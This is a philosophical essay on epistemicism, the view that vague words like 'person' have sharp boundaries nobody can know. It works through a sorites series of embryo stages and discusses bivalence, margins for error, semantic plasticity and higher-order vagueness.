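# Epistemicism about personhood: a sharp boundary that cannot be known

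## What epistemicism says about words like "person" and "agent"

Epistemicism is a theory of vagueness, the feature that words such as "bald", "tall" and "heap" share. Epistemicists think that these words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find, so an exact number of hairs divides the bald from everyone else. Most people think there is no such number. If epistemicists are right about "person", there is a first moment in a human being's gradual development at which a person exists, and nobody could ever know which moment it is.

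A vague predicate is a word or phrase with clear cases, clear non-cases, and borderline cases that careful, competent speakers cannot settle. For "bald", *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) gives Picasso as a clear case and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear non-case. More information does not settle a borderline case. You can count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether to call him bald. The borderline region has no clear edges either. Twilight lies between day and night, but it is as hard to say when twilight begins as when day ends. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for several of the theories below.

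Vague words also generate a paradox called the sorites, from the Greek for "heap". It is usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (Domosławski 2022) illustrates it with sand. One grain is not a heap. If one grain is not a heap, then two grains are not; if two are not, then three are not; and so on, up to 10,000 grains. By applying a single rule 9,999 times, which takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", we reach the false conclusion that 10,000 grains are not a heap. A sorites series is a row of cases like this one, which runs from a clear non-case to a clear case with each case barely different from the next. People can build one for almost any everyday predicate, including "person".

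The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) classifies responses to the paradox. One is to deny that logic applies to vague words, as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell did when they treated vagueness as a defect of ordinary language. Others are to reject a premise or to deny that the premises support the conclusion. Another is to accept the paradox and say that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing, which once led Peter Unger to conclude that, strictly speaking, there are no children.

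Epistemicists accept the argument's logic but reject one of its premises. They accept bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, including vague ones. On their view, one of those 9,999 conditionals is false because, for some number N, N grains do not make a heap but N + 1 grains do. The heap of N + 1 grains is the cutoff, the first member of the series to which the predicate applies.

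### Three claims that can come apart

Epistemicists claim that a vague predicate has a cutoff, that nobody can know where it lies, and that vagueness consists in this ignorance.

Someone could believe in a sharp cutoff and still expect to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a snake's tail, which seems to have no definite starting point but can be located by following the rib cage down. So it takes a further argument to show that the cutoff for "heap" or "person" cannot be known. The best-known argument is that a correct verdict so close to the line would be right by luck, and so would not be knowledge.

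Someone could believe that a word has an unknowable cutoff and still deny that this makes the word vague. Nobody can ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head on the morning he died, but that number isn't vague. The epistemicist must therefore explain what is special about the ignorance in borderline cases. Timothy Williamson, whose *Vagueness* (1994) gave the theory its standard form, ties this ignorance to meaning. He argues that the way a community uses a word fixes its cutoff, and that small changes in use that no speaker would notice would have moved it.

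Identifying vagueness with ignorance has odd consequences. Merricks, in *Varieties of Vagueness*, observes that anyone who got rid of the ignorance would also get rid of the vagueness, so the same case could be vague for the ignorant and not for those who know. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* makes a similar point with an invented language. A speaker who finds a fruit tree can hoot or yelp to tell her companion, and neither signal is precise. Sometimes the choice is hard because either sound might mislead, even though she knows everything about the tree. She doesn't know how her companion will take each sound. An epistemicist can agree that she knows everything about the tree, since on the epistemic view the unknown fact is where "hoot" stops applying. But the example raises the question of why a hard choice between two signals should involve a hidden fact of that kind at all.

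Ancient Stoics held epistemicism, and its main modern defenders are Roy Sorensen, from 1988, and Williamson. Its appeal is largely logical. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, says that it lets us keep both classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, and the plain principles about truth on which "there is a heap" is true just in case there is a heap. In *Classical Investigations*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Williamson recalls that he had always wanted to hold such a view, but for a long time could not answer the objection that a concept with no precise definition cannot have a precise edge. He found the logic easy, and the hard part was explaining why we cannot locate the edge.

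Many philosophers find the result incredible, and epistemicists themselves grant that it offends intuition. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the sorites, the theory seems to multiply mysteries, since it posits unknowable boundaries, patterns of use that nobody can fully know, and an unknowable function from those patterns to the boundaries. Crispin Wright, a critic, thinks in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1995) that without the efforts of Williamson and Sorensen the proposal would look hardly better than a superstition. But he also credits it with the point that, while we observe speakers hesitating and disagreeing over borderline cases, the claim that there is no fact of the matter in those cases is a rough theory of what we observe and needs defending like any other. I think this is the most useful point to remember about the whole debate, because it means that the ordinary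 picture of blurred edges does not win by default.

### What the rivals say

Supervaluationists hold that our use of a word leaves open several acceptable ways to draw a precise boundary for it. "This embryo is a person" is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. As a fertilised egg develops into a child, "this is a person" might be true to degree 0.2, then 0.21, and so on up to 1, with no jump anywhere.

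Defenders of vagueness in the world think that things themselves are unsettled. Dougherty explains in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* that we would still have to acknowledge this vagueness if we were omniscient and spoke a perfectly precise language.

There are others, notably contextualists, who say that the boundary moves with the conversation and so is never at the spot under examination.

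Epistemicists have a standing reply to the first two groups, based on higher-order vagueness. A supervaluationist who tries to avoid a sharp line between persons and non-persons seems to end up with two: one where "person" starts to come out true on some acceptable sharpenings, and one where it starts to come out true on all of them. The degree theorist has a great many, one for each exact degree. Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Supervaluationists have tried various repairs. The reply has force against anyone who rejects epistemicism mainly because it involves sharp lines, but it doesn't show that the epistemicist's line exists, since every view might have a problem here.

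### Which "person", and what an "agent" is

"Person" is ambiguous as well as vague. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intends, for instance whether by "child" she means somebody's offspring of any age or a young human being. She cannot clear up vagueness this way, because if she declares that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, she has replaced the ordinary word with a new one that sounds the same.

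The word "person" is ambiguous. Lawyers call anything that can hold legal rights and duties a person, and in this sense companies are persons, since they own property and sue each other. Many philosophers since John Locke have used the word for a being with certain mental capacities, such as reason and an awareness of itself as lasting through time. In moral philosophy, a person is often a being that matters in a certain way. *Moral status* introduces this idea by contrasting victims with property. Gratuitously harming a person wrongs the victim, whereas gratuitously wrecking a beautiful painting does not wrong the painting, though it may wrong the people who have a claim to it.

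These senses pick out different things. A newborn baby has none of Locke's capacities in any developed form, yet most people think that killing one is as grave as killing an adult; hardly anyone thinks this about dissolving a company. From here on "person" has the moral sense unless the text says otherwise: a person is a being whose moral status equals that of an ordinary adult human. (Whether somebody today is the *same* person as somebody yesterday, the question behind Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake with each other's memories, is a separate matter.)

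Even once we settle which sense of "person" we mean, the word is still vague. You are clearly a person and a painting clearly is not, but there are disputed cases in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* connects arguments about abortion, stem cell research and the treatment of cognitively disabled infants to theoretical disagreements over moral status. We should expect borderline cases partly because most of the properties that philosophers have proposed as the basis of moral status come in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes this point about sentience (the capacity to feel) and sophisticated thought, and concludes that a theory must specify both which property matters and how much of it is enough. Borderline cases can also arise when someone has only some of the relevant properties. Dougherty describes a morally responsible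 person as someone with a cluster of capacities, such as rationality, self-governance and the ability to act on ethical reasons, and then imagines a man, Jones, who is a borderline case because he has some of these capacities and lacks the rest.

An agent is a thing that acts for goals. A woman running for a train is an agent, and so is a cat stalking a bird, but a pebble that reliably rolls downhill is not. People disagree about thermostats, committees and bacteria that swim towards sugar. So "agent", like "person", has clear cases, clear non-cases and disputed ones. Unlike "person", though, "agent" describes what a thing does, and nothing follows from the word by itself about how anyone ought to treat that thing. A cat can be an agent without having the moral status of a human adult, and a newborn can have that status while doing very little that we would call acting for a goal.

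### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing whether the word applies

Some doubts about who is a person come from ignorance of ordinary facts, and others come from vagueness. Suppose that moral status depends partly on being able to feel pain. We may be unsure of a crab's moral status because we don't know whether crabs feel pain, and better experiments might tell us. Now suppose that we have the complete facts about a human embryo, including every cell and connection and whatever it feels, if it feels anything. We may still be unable to say whether it is a person yet, and this remaining doubt comes from vagueness.

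Sorensen, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. His example is a boy whom people cannot class as obese or not by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, try a weight-for-height chart. At each stage the boy is borderline only relative to a method. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible method would settle the question. Murder inquiries provide another example of a relative case. Detectives knew what "murderer" meant, but were sometimes stuck when a suspect had an identical twin, until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

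A word is vague when we could have full information about a thing and still doubt whether the word applies to it. Not everything we can never find out is vague in this sense. Perhaps we will never find out by experiment what, if anything, it is like to be a crab. That would be a permanent gap in our knowledge of crabs, and "feels pain" might still apply to them or not in a clear-cut way.

Two people could know all the same facts about a severely disabled infant and still disagree about its moral status, because one thinks that full moral status rests on an individual's own mental attributes and the other thinks that it comes with belonging to the human species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* treats this as one of the main divisions in its field. Neither side need consider the infant a borderline case, and argument might in principle settle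 their disagreement. But if they agreed on mental attributes, for example, they would still have to decide how much is enough, and a sorites series could be constructed for that question. So isolating the vagueness of "person" requires holding fixed the facts about the being and, as far as possible, the moral theory.

Confusing doubt about the facts with doubt about whether a word applies can lead to two opposite mistakes. One is to stop looking for an answer too soon, which worried Israel Scheffler, a philosopher who distrusted all claims that a question has no answer. For example, many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold, or cold the absence of heat, after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. The other mistake is to keep collecting facts about a being when we already know the relevant ones. A brain scan may help to show whether a fetus can feel pain,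 but if we already know what the fetus can feel and do, another scan will not tell us whether "person" applies.

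## A developing embryo: must there be a first moment of being a person?

Dougherty opens his survey of vagueness in ethics with a case from the philosopher David Manley. A fertilised egg grows in an artificial incubator until it is a child who can survive on its own. At some point we start to give it a higher moral status than a cat. But a powerful enough microscope would show only cells multiplying and specialising, one small event after another. Is there a specific millisecond at which the embryo overtakes the cat in moral status? Must particular strands of protein bind together before it becomes wrong to terminate the embryo and spare the cat?

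Dougherty builds a sorites argument from this. We may terminate a single-cell zygote rather than a cat. If we may do so at one moment, we may still do so a millisecond later. So we may terminate a three-year-old child rather than a cat. Nobody accepts that conclusion, and the obvious premise to reject is the one about milliseconds. Epistemicists reject it because they think that at some millisecond termination stops being permissible.

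An embryo that outranks a cat might still fall short of being a person, which takes the moral status of an ordinary adult human. So "person" needs a series of its own. Suppose that we record the complete state of the developing human 1,000 times between the zygote and the child's third birthday. We make 800 of the records before birth, about eight hours apart, and the other 200 afterwards, every five or six days. Stage 1 is the zygote and stage 1,000 is the three-year-old. Suppose also that stage 500, at about 24 weeks, is a borderline case, even for people who know all the facts about it and agree on the moral theory. (Anyone who thinks that a fetus of that age is a clear case can choose a different number.)

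Someone who thinks that we are persons from conception will object that stage 1 is already a person. But fertilisation takes hours, so we can build a similar series for her view, starting with a sperm approaching an egg.

### Why there is a first stage in classical logic

Stage 2 either is a person or isn't. If it is, it is the first person in the series, because stage 1 isn't one. If it isn't, we ask the same question about stage 3, and so on until we reach a stage that is a person. If no stage up to 999 is a person, then the first person is stage 1,000, which we already agreed is one. So some stage is the first person, whatever the answers are. The same reasoning works for a series of billions of stages a millisecond apart.

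Besides the two clear cases at the ends, the argument relies on only two logical principles. One is excluded middle, the principle that each stage either is a person or isn't. The other is argument by cases, the rule that if a conclusion follows from each of two alternatives, and one of them holds, then the conclusion holds. The argument is hard to reject because neither principle seems to be one that only epistemicists accept.

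Supervaluationists can agree that there is a first stage at which the embryo is a person, because some stage comes first on every acceptable sharpening of "person". But the first stage differs between sharpenings, so it is not true of any particular stage that it comes first. Epistemicists go further and accept bivalence, the principle that every statement of the form "the embryo is a person at stage n" is either true or false.

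### Williamson's proof of bivalence

Williamson argues in *Vagueness* that nobody can coherently deny bivalence for a borderline statement. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, set out his argument line by line. Applied to stage 500, the argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that bivalence fails for stage 500, so that neither "stage 500 is a person" nor "stage 500 is not a person" is true.
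2. "Stage 500 is a person" is true if and only if stage 500 is a person.
3. "Stage 500 is not a person" is true if and only if stage 500 is not a person.
4. Lines 2 and 3 let us drop the talk of truth from line 1. This gives: it is not the case that either stage 500 is a person or stage 500 is not a person.
5. To deny "A or B" is to deny A and also to deny B (one of De Morgan's laws). So stage 500 is not a person, and it is not the case that stage 500 is not a person.

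Line 5 is a contradiction, even in intuitionistic logic, a weaker system without the law of excluded middle. So we have to reject the supposition in line 1.

Lines 2 and 3 are instances of a schema associated with the logician Alfred Tarski. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, gives the general version that Williamson uses: if an utterance says that P, then it is true if and only if P, and false if and only if not P. The opening "if" clause excludes utterances that say nothing. When Macbeth says "this dagger is sharp" and there is no dagger, perhaps he has said nothing that could be true or false. In that case, his utterance is not a counterexample to bivalence.

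Someone who thinks that "stage 500 is a person" is neither true nor false has a reason to doubt lines 2 and 3, even though they sound like platitudes. On her view the sentence is between true and false, but the claim that it is true is plainly false, so the two halves of line 2 don't match. Wright suggests that she should accept line 2 only on a weak reading, on which whenever one half is true, so is the other. This reading doesn't let her infer "stage 500 is not a person" from "the sentence is not true", so the proof fails. Pelletier and Stainton draw the same conclusion, and say that in an important sense the schema already presupposes bivalence.

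They also complain that Williamson uses "bivalence" in an unusual sense. It normally means that there are exactly two truth values and that every sentence has one of them, but the proof concerns the claim that, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. The second claim can be true when the first is false, if "not P" is true whenever P is anything other than true. Someone who understands "not" in this way can believe in a third truth value without asserting line 1.

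Williamson defends the schema with a challenge. If somebody says that stage 500 is a person, what could make her statement true other than stage 500 being a person, and what could make it fail to be true other than stage 500 not being one? This is hard to answer, but Pelletier and Stainton suspect that the challenge persuades only people who already think that a thing must either have a property or lack it. I think they are right. If "person" stands for a sharp property, which each stage has or lacks, then bivalence follows without a proof. If it doesn't, we have no reason to think that a statement which fails to be true must be false. Either way, the proof should not change anyone's mind. The assumption that words like "person" stand for sharp properties is very common among people who study meaning, though, and many of them would be surprised to learn that it commits them to epistemicism.

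Supervaluationists reject line 2 because they identify truth with truth on all acceptable sharpenings. Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, argues that this forces them to restrict ordinary rules of inference, including argument by cases. On their view, the premise that stage 500 is a person entails that "stage 500 is a person" is true, and the premise that it isn't entails that the statement is false. They also accept that stage 500 either is or isn't a person. Argument by cases would then show that the statement is either true or false, which they deny, so they have to restrict the rule. People use argument by cases constantly, and it would be uncomfortable to have to check for vagueness each time.

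I think Wright's own response is better than either of these. He thinks that opponents of epistemicism should never have asserted line 1. If stage 500 were neither a person nor a non-person, two competent people who disagreed about it would both be wrong. But we ordinarily allow competent people to disagree about borderline cases, and Wright takes this to be essential to vagueness. So he thinks a borderline case is left open, compatible with either verdict. Someone who accepts this doesn't make the supposition that Williamson refutes. She also cannot say outright, though, that there is no cutoff. She can say that no stage that is definitely not a person comes right before one that definitely is, but an epistemicist agrees with that.

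### Is there anything to be ignorant of?

Dorr points out that we can make the argument without mentioning truth. Either stage 500 is a person or it isn't. We don't know that it is, and we don't know that it isn't. So, either way, there is something we don't know.

The natural reply that there is nothing to know is hard to combine with the admission that nobody knows. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* derives a contradiction from the two. You are ignorant of a fact when it obtains and you don't know it. Suppose that nobody knows whether the embryo is a person at stage 500, and that nobody is ignorant of any fact about the matter. If it were a person, we would be ignorant of that fact, so it isn't a person. If it weren't a person, we would be ignorant of that fact too, so it isn't the case that it isn't a person, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

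The paper's own theory is that we decline to answer borderline questions for reasons that have nothing to do with ignorance. Suppose you can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. If someone who can't see the glass asks whether it is at least 65% full, "I don't know" is the right answer. If he asks whether it is *pretty* full, "I don't know" is misleading, because he will think you can't see the glass very well. This is good evidence that the two kinds of question differ. But because of the derivation, a defender of the theory has to give up the claim, accepted by nearly everyone who has written on the subject, that nobody knows the answer in borderline cases.

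### What could put the cutoff at one stage

Even if the argument for a first stage is sound, we still have no idea which stage it is or what makes it that stage. We would have reasoned in exactly the same way if it had been stage 212 or stage 803. Wright says that epistemicists have two main tasks: to make the sharp cutoffs credible, and to explain why we can't find them. Williamson attempts the second by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. Wright's most basic criticism is that epistemicists have no account of what makes a vague word refer to one precise property and not to another very close to it. What in our attitudes, intentions or practices with the word "tall" could settle that the threshold is, say, 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches? He calls the belief that something does "semantic mysticism".

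We know less about the hidden threshold for "person" than about the one for "tall", which would be a height. The stage numbers in our series only mark how far the human has developed, and we have no agreed quantity that they measure.

Wright also considers words that we use in order to be vague. If I ask you to stand "roughly here", I seem to be deliberately making my request less exact. On the epistemic view, I have replaced one exact request with another whose limits I can't know. But nobody who says "roughly here" thinks she is setting exact limits for anyone to discover.

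Williamson answers that our use of a word fixes its meaning, so if two communities used "person" in exactly the same way in the same surroundings, the word would have the same cutoff for both. But no formula takes us from the pattern of use to the cutoff, and the connection might be too chaotic for anyone to survey. He adds that his rivals have no formula either, since supervaluationists, for example, can't calculate which sharpenings are acceptable.

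In *What makes it a heap?* (1996), Williamson traces much of the resistance to his view to the idea that we can get from the truths stated in some favoured language to all other truths. Someone with this idea will expect to be able to work out the cutoff from more basic facts, and will conclude that there is no cutoff if we can't. In his reply to Wright, *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* (1996), Williamson holds that we can grasp what we are saying without being in a position to see whether it is true.

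I think these replies establish less than Williamson needs. If there is a cutoff, they make it unsurprising that we can't calculate it, but they give us no reason to think there is one. Rosanna Keefe, another critic, compares the situation to an exam. The rule that identical scripts should get the same mark is sensible, but it doesn't settle where the pass mark is. Similarly, the rule that identical use gives identical meaning doesn't settle where "person" starts to apply, or show that it starts at an exact point. According to *Vague, So Untrue*, the facts that determine meaning don't single out one property for "red", even if we include the causal links between speakers and properties and how natural the properties are. It is hard to see why "person" would be different.

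Some worry that there are too few facts about use to fix a sharp boundary. Williamson answers that falsehood is the default. If our use of "person" doesn't do enough to make the word apply to stage 500, then it doesn't apply, and "stage 500 is a person" is false.

Williamson takes this view quite far. Suppose we invent the word "dommal" and stipulate only that all dogs are dommals and that only mammals are dommals. Most people would say we haven't decided whether a cat is a dommal, but Williamson is content to say that it isn't. Wright replies with the example of a hiring committee that has agreed to interview Jones, and to interview nobody without a PhD, and has then adjourned. We wouldn't conclude that Dr Smith won't get an interview. An epistemicist might answer that the committee will meet again, whereas the cat has to be classified by the word as it stands now. But people also go on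 refining the word "person", in courts and elsewhere, so the analogy with the committee isn't obviously unfair.

Dorr asks whether a default of falsehood can settle every case in which our use of a word is evenly balanced. Perhaps our use of "Kilimanjaro" fits two slightly different candidates for the mountain equally well, and yet the name refers to just one of them. Mathematicians use "i" for a square root of minus one, but there are two such roots and nothing in our use favours either. A default of falsehood doesn't determine which candidate such a word refers to. It works better for a word like "person", which can fail to apply. Even so, suppose that speakers also had a word "preperson" for the stages before personhood, and that their use of both words was evenly balanced at stage 500. The default would make stage 500 neither a person nor a preperson, although speakers meant every stage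 to be one or the other. It is also odd that a rule about words should decide every evenly balanced case against the embryo.

Another problem, as Pelletier and Stainton point out, is that if slight changes in how we use a word move its cutoff without our noticing, then for all we know, in every argument that seems valid a word changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Epistemicism would then preserve classical logic but make it much less useful.

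As a fallback, Williamson argues that we should accept epistemicism even if we can't answer every philosophical objection to it, because classical logic and the standard theory of truth are simpler, more powerful and better tested than their competitors. This is a reasonable way to choose a theory, so the strength of his argument depends largely on whether those competitors avoid the problem.

### Whether other theories escape

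*How to Resist Epistemicism* (MacFarlane 2019) separates bivalence from Hidden Boundaries, the claim that vague words impose boundaries that nobody can know. People find the hidden boundaries incredible, but many respond by rejecting bivalence. MacFarlane thinks this doesn't help, because most rival theories, as epistemicists like to point out, also have sharp lines, and nobody knows where those lie. Anyone who holds such a theory has to explain why we can't find the lines, and once she has done that, she might as well accept bivalence.

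MacFarlane therefore argues against hidden boundaries directly. He starts with Paul Grice's idea that when we mean something by our words, we intend our hearers to recognise what we are trying to convey. This idea alone does not threaten epistemicism, because I can tell you that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building when neither of us knows the height of either. In the same way, I can tell you that George is above the threshold for "tall" when neither of us knows where that threshold is.

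The trouble is that speakers have some freedom in how they use words like "large". MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table, ranging from 92 down to 52 millimetres across. If I say "give me the large apple", I am treating only the biggest as large. If I say "give me a few of the large apples", I am treating several of them as large, and I haven't misused the word either time. So any threshold for "large" depends partly on what I have in mind. Usually I don't have an exact threshold in mind, so there is no such intention for you to recognise.

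On MacFarlane's alternative, speakers share a set of constraints. We might have agreed that the 84-millimetre apple counts as large and that the 75-millimetre one doesn't. Between them there is no fact about where "large" begins, and we have only a partly settled plan for using the word. He points out that we would naturally say we *could count* the 80-millimetre apple as large, but that it would be odd to say it *might be* large and we can't tell. When we call an apple large without knowing its exact size, we rule out certain combinations of facts and plans, such as its being 83 millimetres across while we plan to count only apples of 84 or more as large. Because MacFarlane treats the threshold as a matter of planning, he can keep classical logic and accept that each apple either is large or isn't, without positing a hidden boundary.

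This is the most attractive way out for "large", but it fits "person" less well. A doctor and a judge who disagree about stage 500 don't think they are free to set the threshold to suit their purposes, and MacFarlane himself accepts that without that freedom, Grice's idea is no problem for epistemicists. The way people talk also counts against MacFarlane. They say that a fetus at 24 weeks might be a person and that they can't tell, but "We could count it as one" sounds flippant. Some of this talk may come from doubts about the facts or about moral theory, and it might fade if we settled those.

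MacFarlane thinks that even a realist about which things are better than others should treat where "good" begins as a matter for planning. A realist about degrees of moral status could treat "person" the same way. She would then have to accept that we can discover how much moral status an embryo has at each stage, but that it is up to us where personhood begins.

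## A correct guess at the boundary: why it would not be knowledge

Suppose that epistemicists are right and that the first person in our series is stage 500. Ruth looks through the 1,000 records and concludes that the embryo becomes a person at stage 500. She is right, but Williamson would deny that she knows it, even if she didn't pick the number at random but had studied the records for years and thought about moral status as carefully as anybody ever has. Epistemicists need a reason for this denial, since otherwise the boundary might be something we could know but haven't yet found.

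### Judging a tree by eye

Suppose you look at a tree across a field. It has 20,000 leaves, and you can see that it has thousands. You also get a strong feeling that it has exactly 20,000, and you believe it. You still don't know it, because if one more leaf had fallen that morning, the tree would have looked the same, and you would have had the same feeling and been wrong.

Philosophers call this rough kind of knowledge inexact. Anna Mahtani explains it in the LSE interview *Thinking precisely about vagueness* (2014) by asking how many words are on the page you are reading. You may know that there are more than 1,000 and fewer than 3,000. But even a true belief about the exact number isn't knowledge, because she could have added a word without your noticing.

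Both examples rely on safety, the condition that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. So you can know that there is a tree in the field even though someone could have felled it last winter, as long as nobody came close to doing so. Williamson has no formula for how close a possible mistake must be before it destroys knowledge. He thinks this vagueness matches the vagueness of "know".

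When you judge an amount, safety requires a margin for error. Suppose that a tree has 20,000 leaves, that you can't see a difference of 2,000, and that the tree could easily have had up to 2,000 more or fewer. Then you can know by looking that it has at least 18,000, because you would have been right even with 2,000 fewer. You can't know by looking that it has at least 19,000, even though it does. The margin for error here is 2,000 leaves. As Dorr states it, the ordinary form of the principle is that if you know something is so, it is so in every situation sufficiently like yours.

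### Why the embryo is not like the tree

The tree could easily have had one leaf fewer, but stage 500 could not easily have failed to be a person. "Stage 500" stands for a complete state of a developing human. If a being in that state is a person, any being exactly like it would also be a person, whatever else had happened. (If moral status depends partly on a being's surroundings, we can include those in the records.) Similarly, if stage 499 isn't a person, it couldn't have been one. So what Ruth believes is not false in any situation, close or remote, and her guess passes the safety test as easily as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

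The same problem arises for other vague words. Dorr points out that the ordinary principle can't explain why we don't know whether 100 grains can make a heap, since the answer, whatever it is, could not have been different. Williamson's example in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* is the number 17, a borderline case of a small number. If 17 is small, it is necessarily small.

A mathematical example shows that the simple safety test was already too weak. Suppose a man decides, for no reason, to believe a difficult theorem. The theorem couldn't have been false, so his belief passes the test, but he doesn't know that the theorem is true. Williamson explains this by saying that the man could easily have chosen in the same way to believe a different mathematical sentence, which was false. Williamson therefore thinks we have reasons unconnected with vagueness to look beyond the one proposition that somebody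 believes.

### Changing the meaning instead of the facts

Williamson distinguishes two ways in which a true sentence could have been false. The facts could have been different, or the words could have had a different meaning. "Jack is bald" could have been false because Jack had more hair, or because people used "bald" slightly differently, so that it applied only to people with slightly less hair than he has. Most discussions of safety concern the first way, but Williamson thinks the ignorance involved in vagueness comes from the second.

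Vecsey (2012), in *On the Epistemic Status of Borderline Cases*, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a man with 3,831 hairs is bald and a man with 3,832 is not. Someone who says a man with 3,831 hairs is bald is right. But if the use of "bald" had been very slightly different, 3,831 hairs would have been too many, and she would have said the same words and been wrong. Nobody would have noticed the change, because nobody can keep track of everything that influences how a whole community uses a word.

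Semantic plasticity, a term Williamson takes from John Hawthorne, is the tendency of a word's exact reference to shift with small changes in use that speakers do not notice. If "person" is plastic, Ruth's guess fails to be knowledge for the same reason as the guess about baldness. If a few thousand strangers had been a little slower to call a fetus a person, the cutoff for the word would have been, say, stage 503. Ruth, who has never met these strangers, would still have said "the embryo becomes a person at stage 500", and she would have been wrong.

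This does not mean that the strangers' talk would have taken away the embryo's moral status. The embryo would have been just as it is. What would have changed is which property Ruth was talking about when she said "person". (Some philosophers doubt that moral words shift as easily as "bald" does, and a later section takes up the question.)

On Dorr's version of the revised principle, if you know something by making a certain judgement, then you judge truly in every sufficiently similar situation where you make that judgement. He notes that this relies on an awkward assumption, that a judgement is a sort of inner utterance that could have had a different content and still been the same judgement. He suggests avoiding this by speaking of mechanisms instead, an idea he credits to Sainsbury. On that version, you know something only if the mechanism that caused your belief couldn't easily have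 caused a false one.

On Williamson's account, vagueness depends on the words we use as well as on what we say with them. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub, and we can assume that they mean the same. It is slightly vague when the plant first evolved. "All furze is furze" is trivial and definite. "All furze is gorse" says the same thing, but Williamson thinks it isn't definite, because people could easily have applied one word slightly more broadly than the other.

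### Forty stages

We can quantify Ruth's ignorance in an idealised case. Suppose that the cutoff is 500, and that small, unnoticed differences in use could easily have put it at any stage from 480 to 520, but nowhere else. Suppose also that this margin of 20 would have been the same wherever the cutoff was. Real use wouldn't have such exact limits, and if it did, nobody could discover them.

Stage 530 is a person wherever the cutoff falls in this range, so vagueness doesn't stop us from knowing that it is one. Stage 510 is also a person, but if the cutoff had been 515, "stage 510 is a person" would have been false, and we wouldn't have noticed. So nobody can know that stage 510 is a person. Stage 520 is the first person for which this problem doesn't arise. Similarly, "stage 479 is not a person" is true wherever the cutoff falls, while "stage 480 is not a person" would have been false if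 the cutoff had been 480. That leaves 40 stages, from 480 to 519, that nobody can classify. They cover a little over 13 days of the pregnancy, and 20 of them are persons.

A single close possibility of error makes a belief unsafe and so prevents knowledge, however likely the belief is to be true. "Stage 510 is a person" is therefore not known, even though it is true on 31 of the 41 possible cutoffs. Ruth's own guess is true on only one of them.

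*Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* explains that, for followers of Williamson, a sentence is definitely true if it is true under every interpretation that could easily have been correct without our noticing any difference. A sentence containing a plastic word can still be definitely true. For example, "Stage 500 is either a person or not a person" is true wherever the cutoff is. Magidor points out in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* that definite truths can be unknown for other reasons, as some precise truths of mathematics are.

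### Knowing that you know

Suppose that Ruth also believes that stage 525 is a person. She can know this, since 525 is above 520, but she doesn't know that she knows it. If the cutoff had been 520, stage 525 would still have been a person, but the cutoff could then easily have been anywhere up to 540, so Ruth wouldn't have known it. She would still have thought that she did, so her actual belief that she knows could easily have been false. To know that she knows, she needs a stage that is above the threshold for knowledge even when the cutoff is 520, and the first such stage is 540.

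| | Person | Not a person |
|---|---|---|
| True | from stage 500 | up to stage 499 |
| Someone can know it | from stage 520 | up to stage 479 |
| Someone can know that she knows it | from stage 540 | up to stage 459 |
| Someone can know that she knows that she knows it | from stage 560 | up to stage 439 |

The tree works in the same way. If it has 20,000 leaves, you can know by looking that there are at least 18,000. To know that you know this, you would need a tree with at least 22,000. Many philosophers once assumed that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it, and Williamson's argument from inexact knowledge is a well-known reason to reject this assumption. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that the argument inappropriately identifies two kinds of knowledge. What you learn by looking at a tree differs from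 what you learn by thinking about how good your eyesight is, and it isn't obvious that the same margin applies to both.

If Williamson is right, though, he can explain higher-order vagueness, the fact that the borderline region has no clear edges. In *Vagueness*, he asked when Rembrandt became old, and then when Rembrandt became *clearly* old, which is just as hard to answer. *Eliminability of HOV* cites this passage as a classic statement of the problem. In our series, the embryo is definitely a person from stage 520. But because the cutoff could easily have been anywhere from 480 to 520, the start of "definitely a person" could easily have been anywhere from 500 to 540. So "definitely a person" has 40 borderline cases of its own, from stage 500 to stage 539. The epistemicist doesn't need a new theory for this, because the edge of the borderline region is sharp, like the cutoff itself, and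 hidden for the same reason.

### The three-year-old and the twenty-sixth "know"

Each added "know" raises the threshold by 20 stages. With 25 it reaches stage 1,000, the three-year-old, and with 26 she falls below it. Nobody has thoughts with 26 nested "knows", but we can use "definitely" instead, and the sentence "A three-year-old is a person" becomes untrue when we put 26 "definitely"s in front of it.

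Critics of the margin principles find consequences like this unacceptable, and we can turn this one into a new sorites argument. One margin principle is that if anybody knows that a stage is a person, the stage before it is a person too. Suppose we know that the three-year-old is a person, know that we know it, and so on, up to 999 "knows". Suppose we also know the margin principles this thoroughly and can draw the obvious conclusions from what we know. Then each step back down the series removes one "know". After 999 steps we reach stage 1 with none left, and it follows that the zygote is a person.

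An epistemicist has to deny that we have all this knowledge. That seems tolerable for knowledge, since we do seem to know less about our own knowledge at each further level. It is harder to accept that a three-year-old isn't definitely a person at every level.

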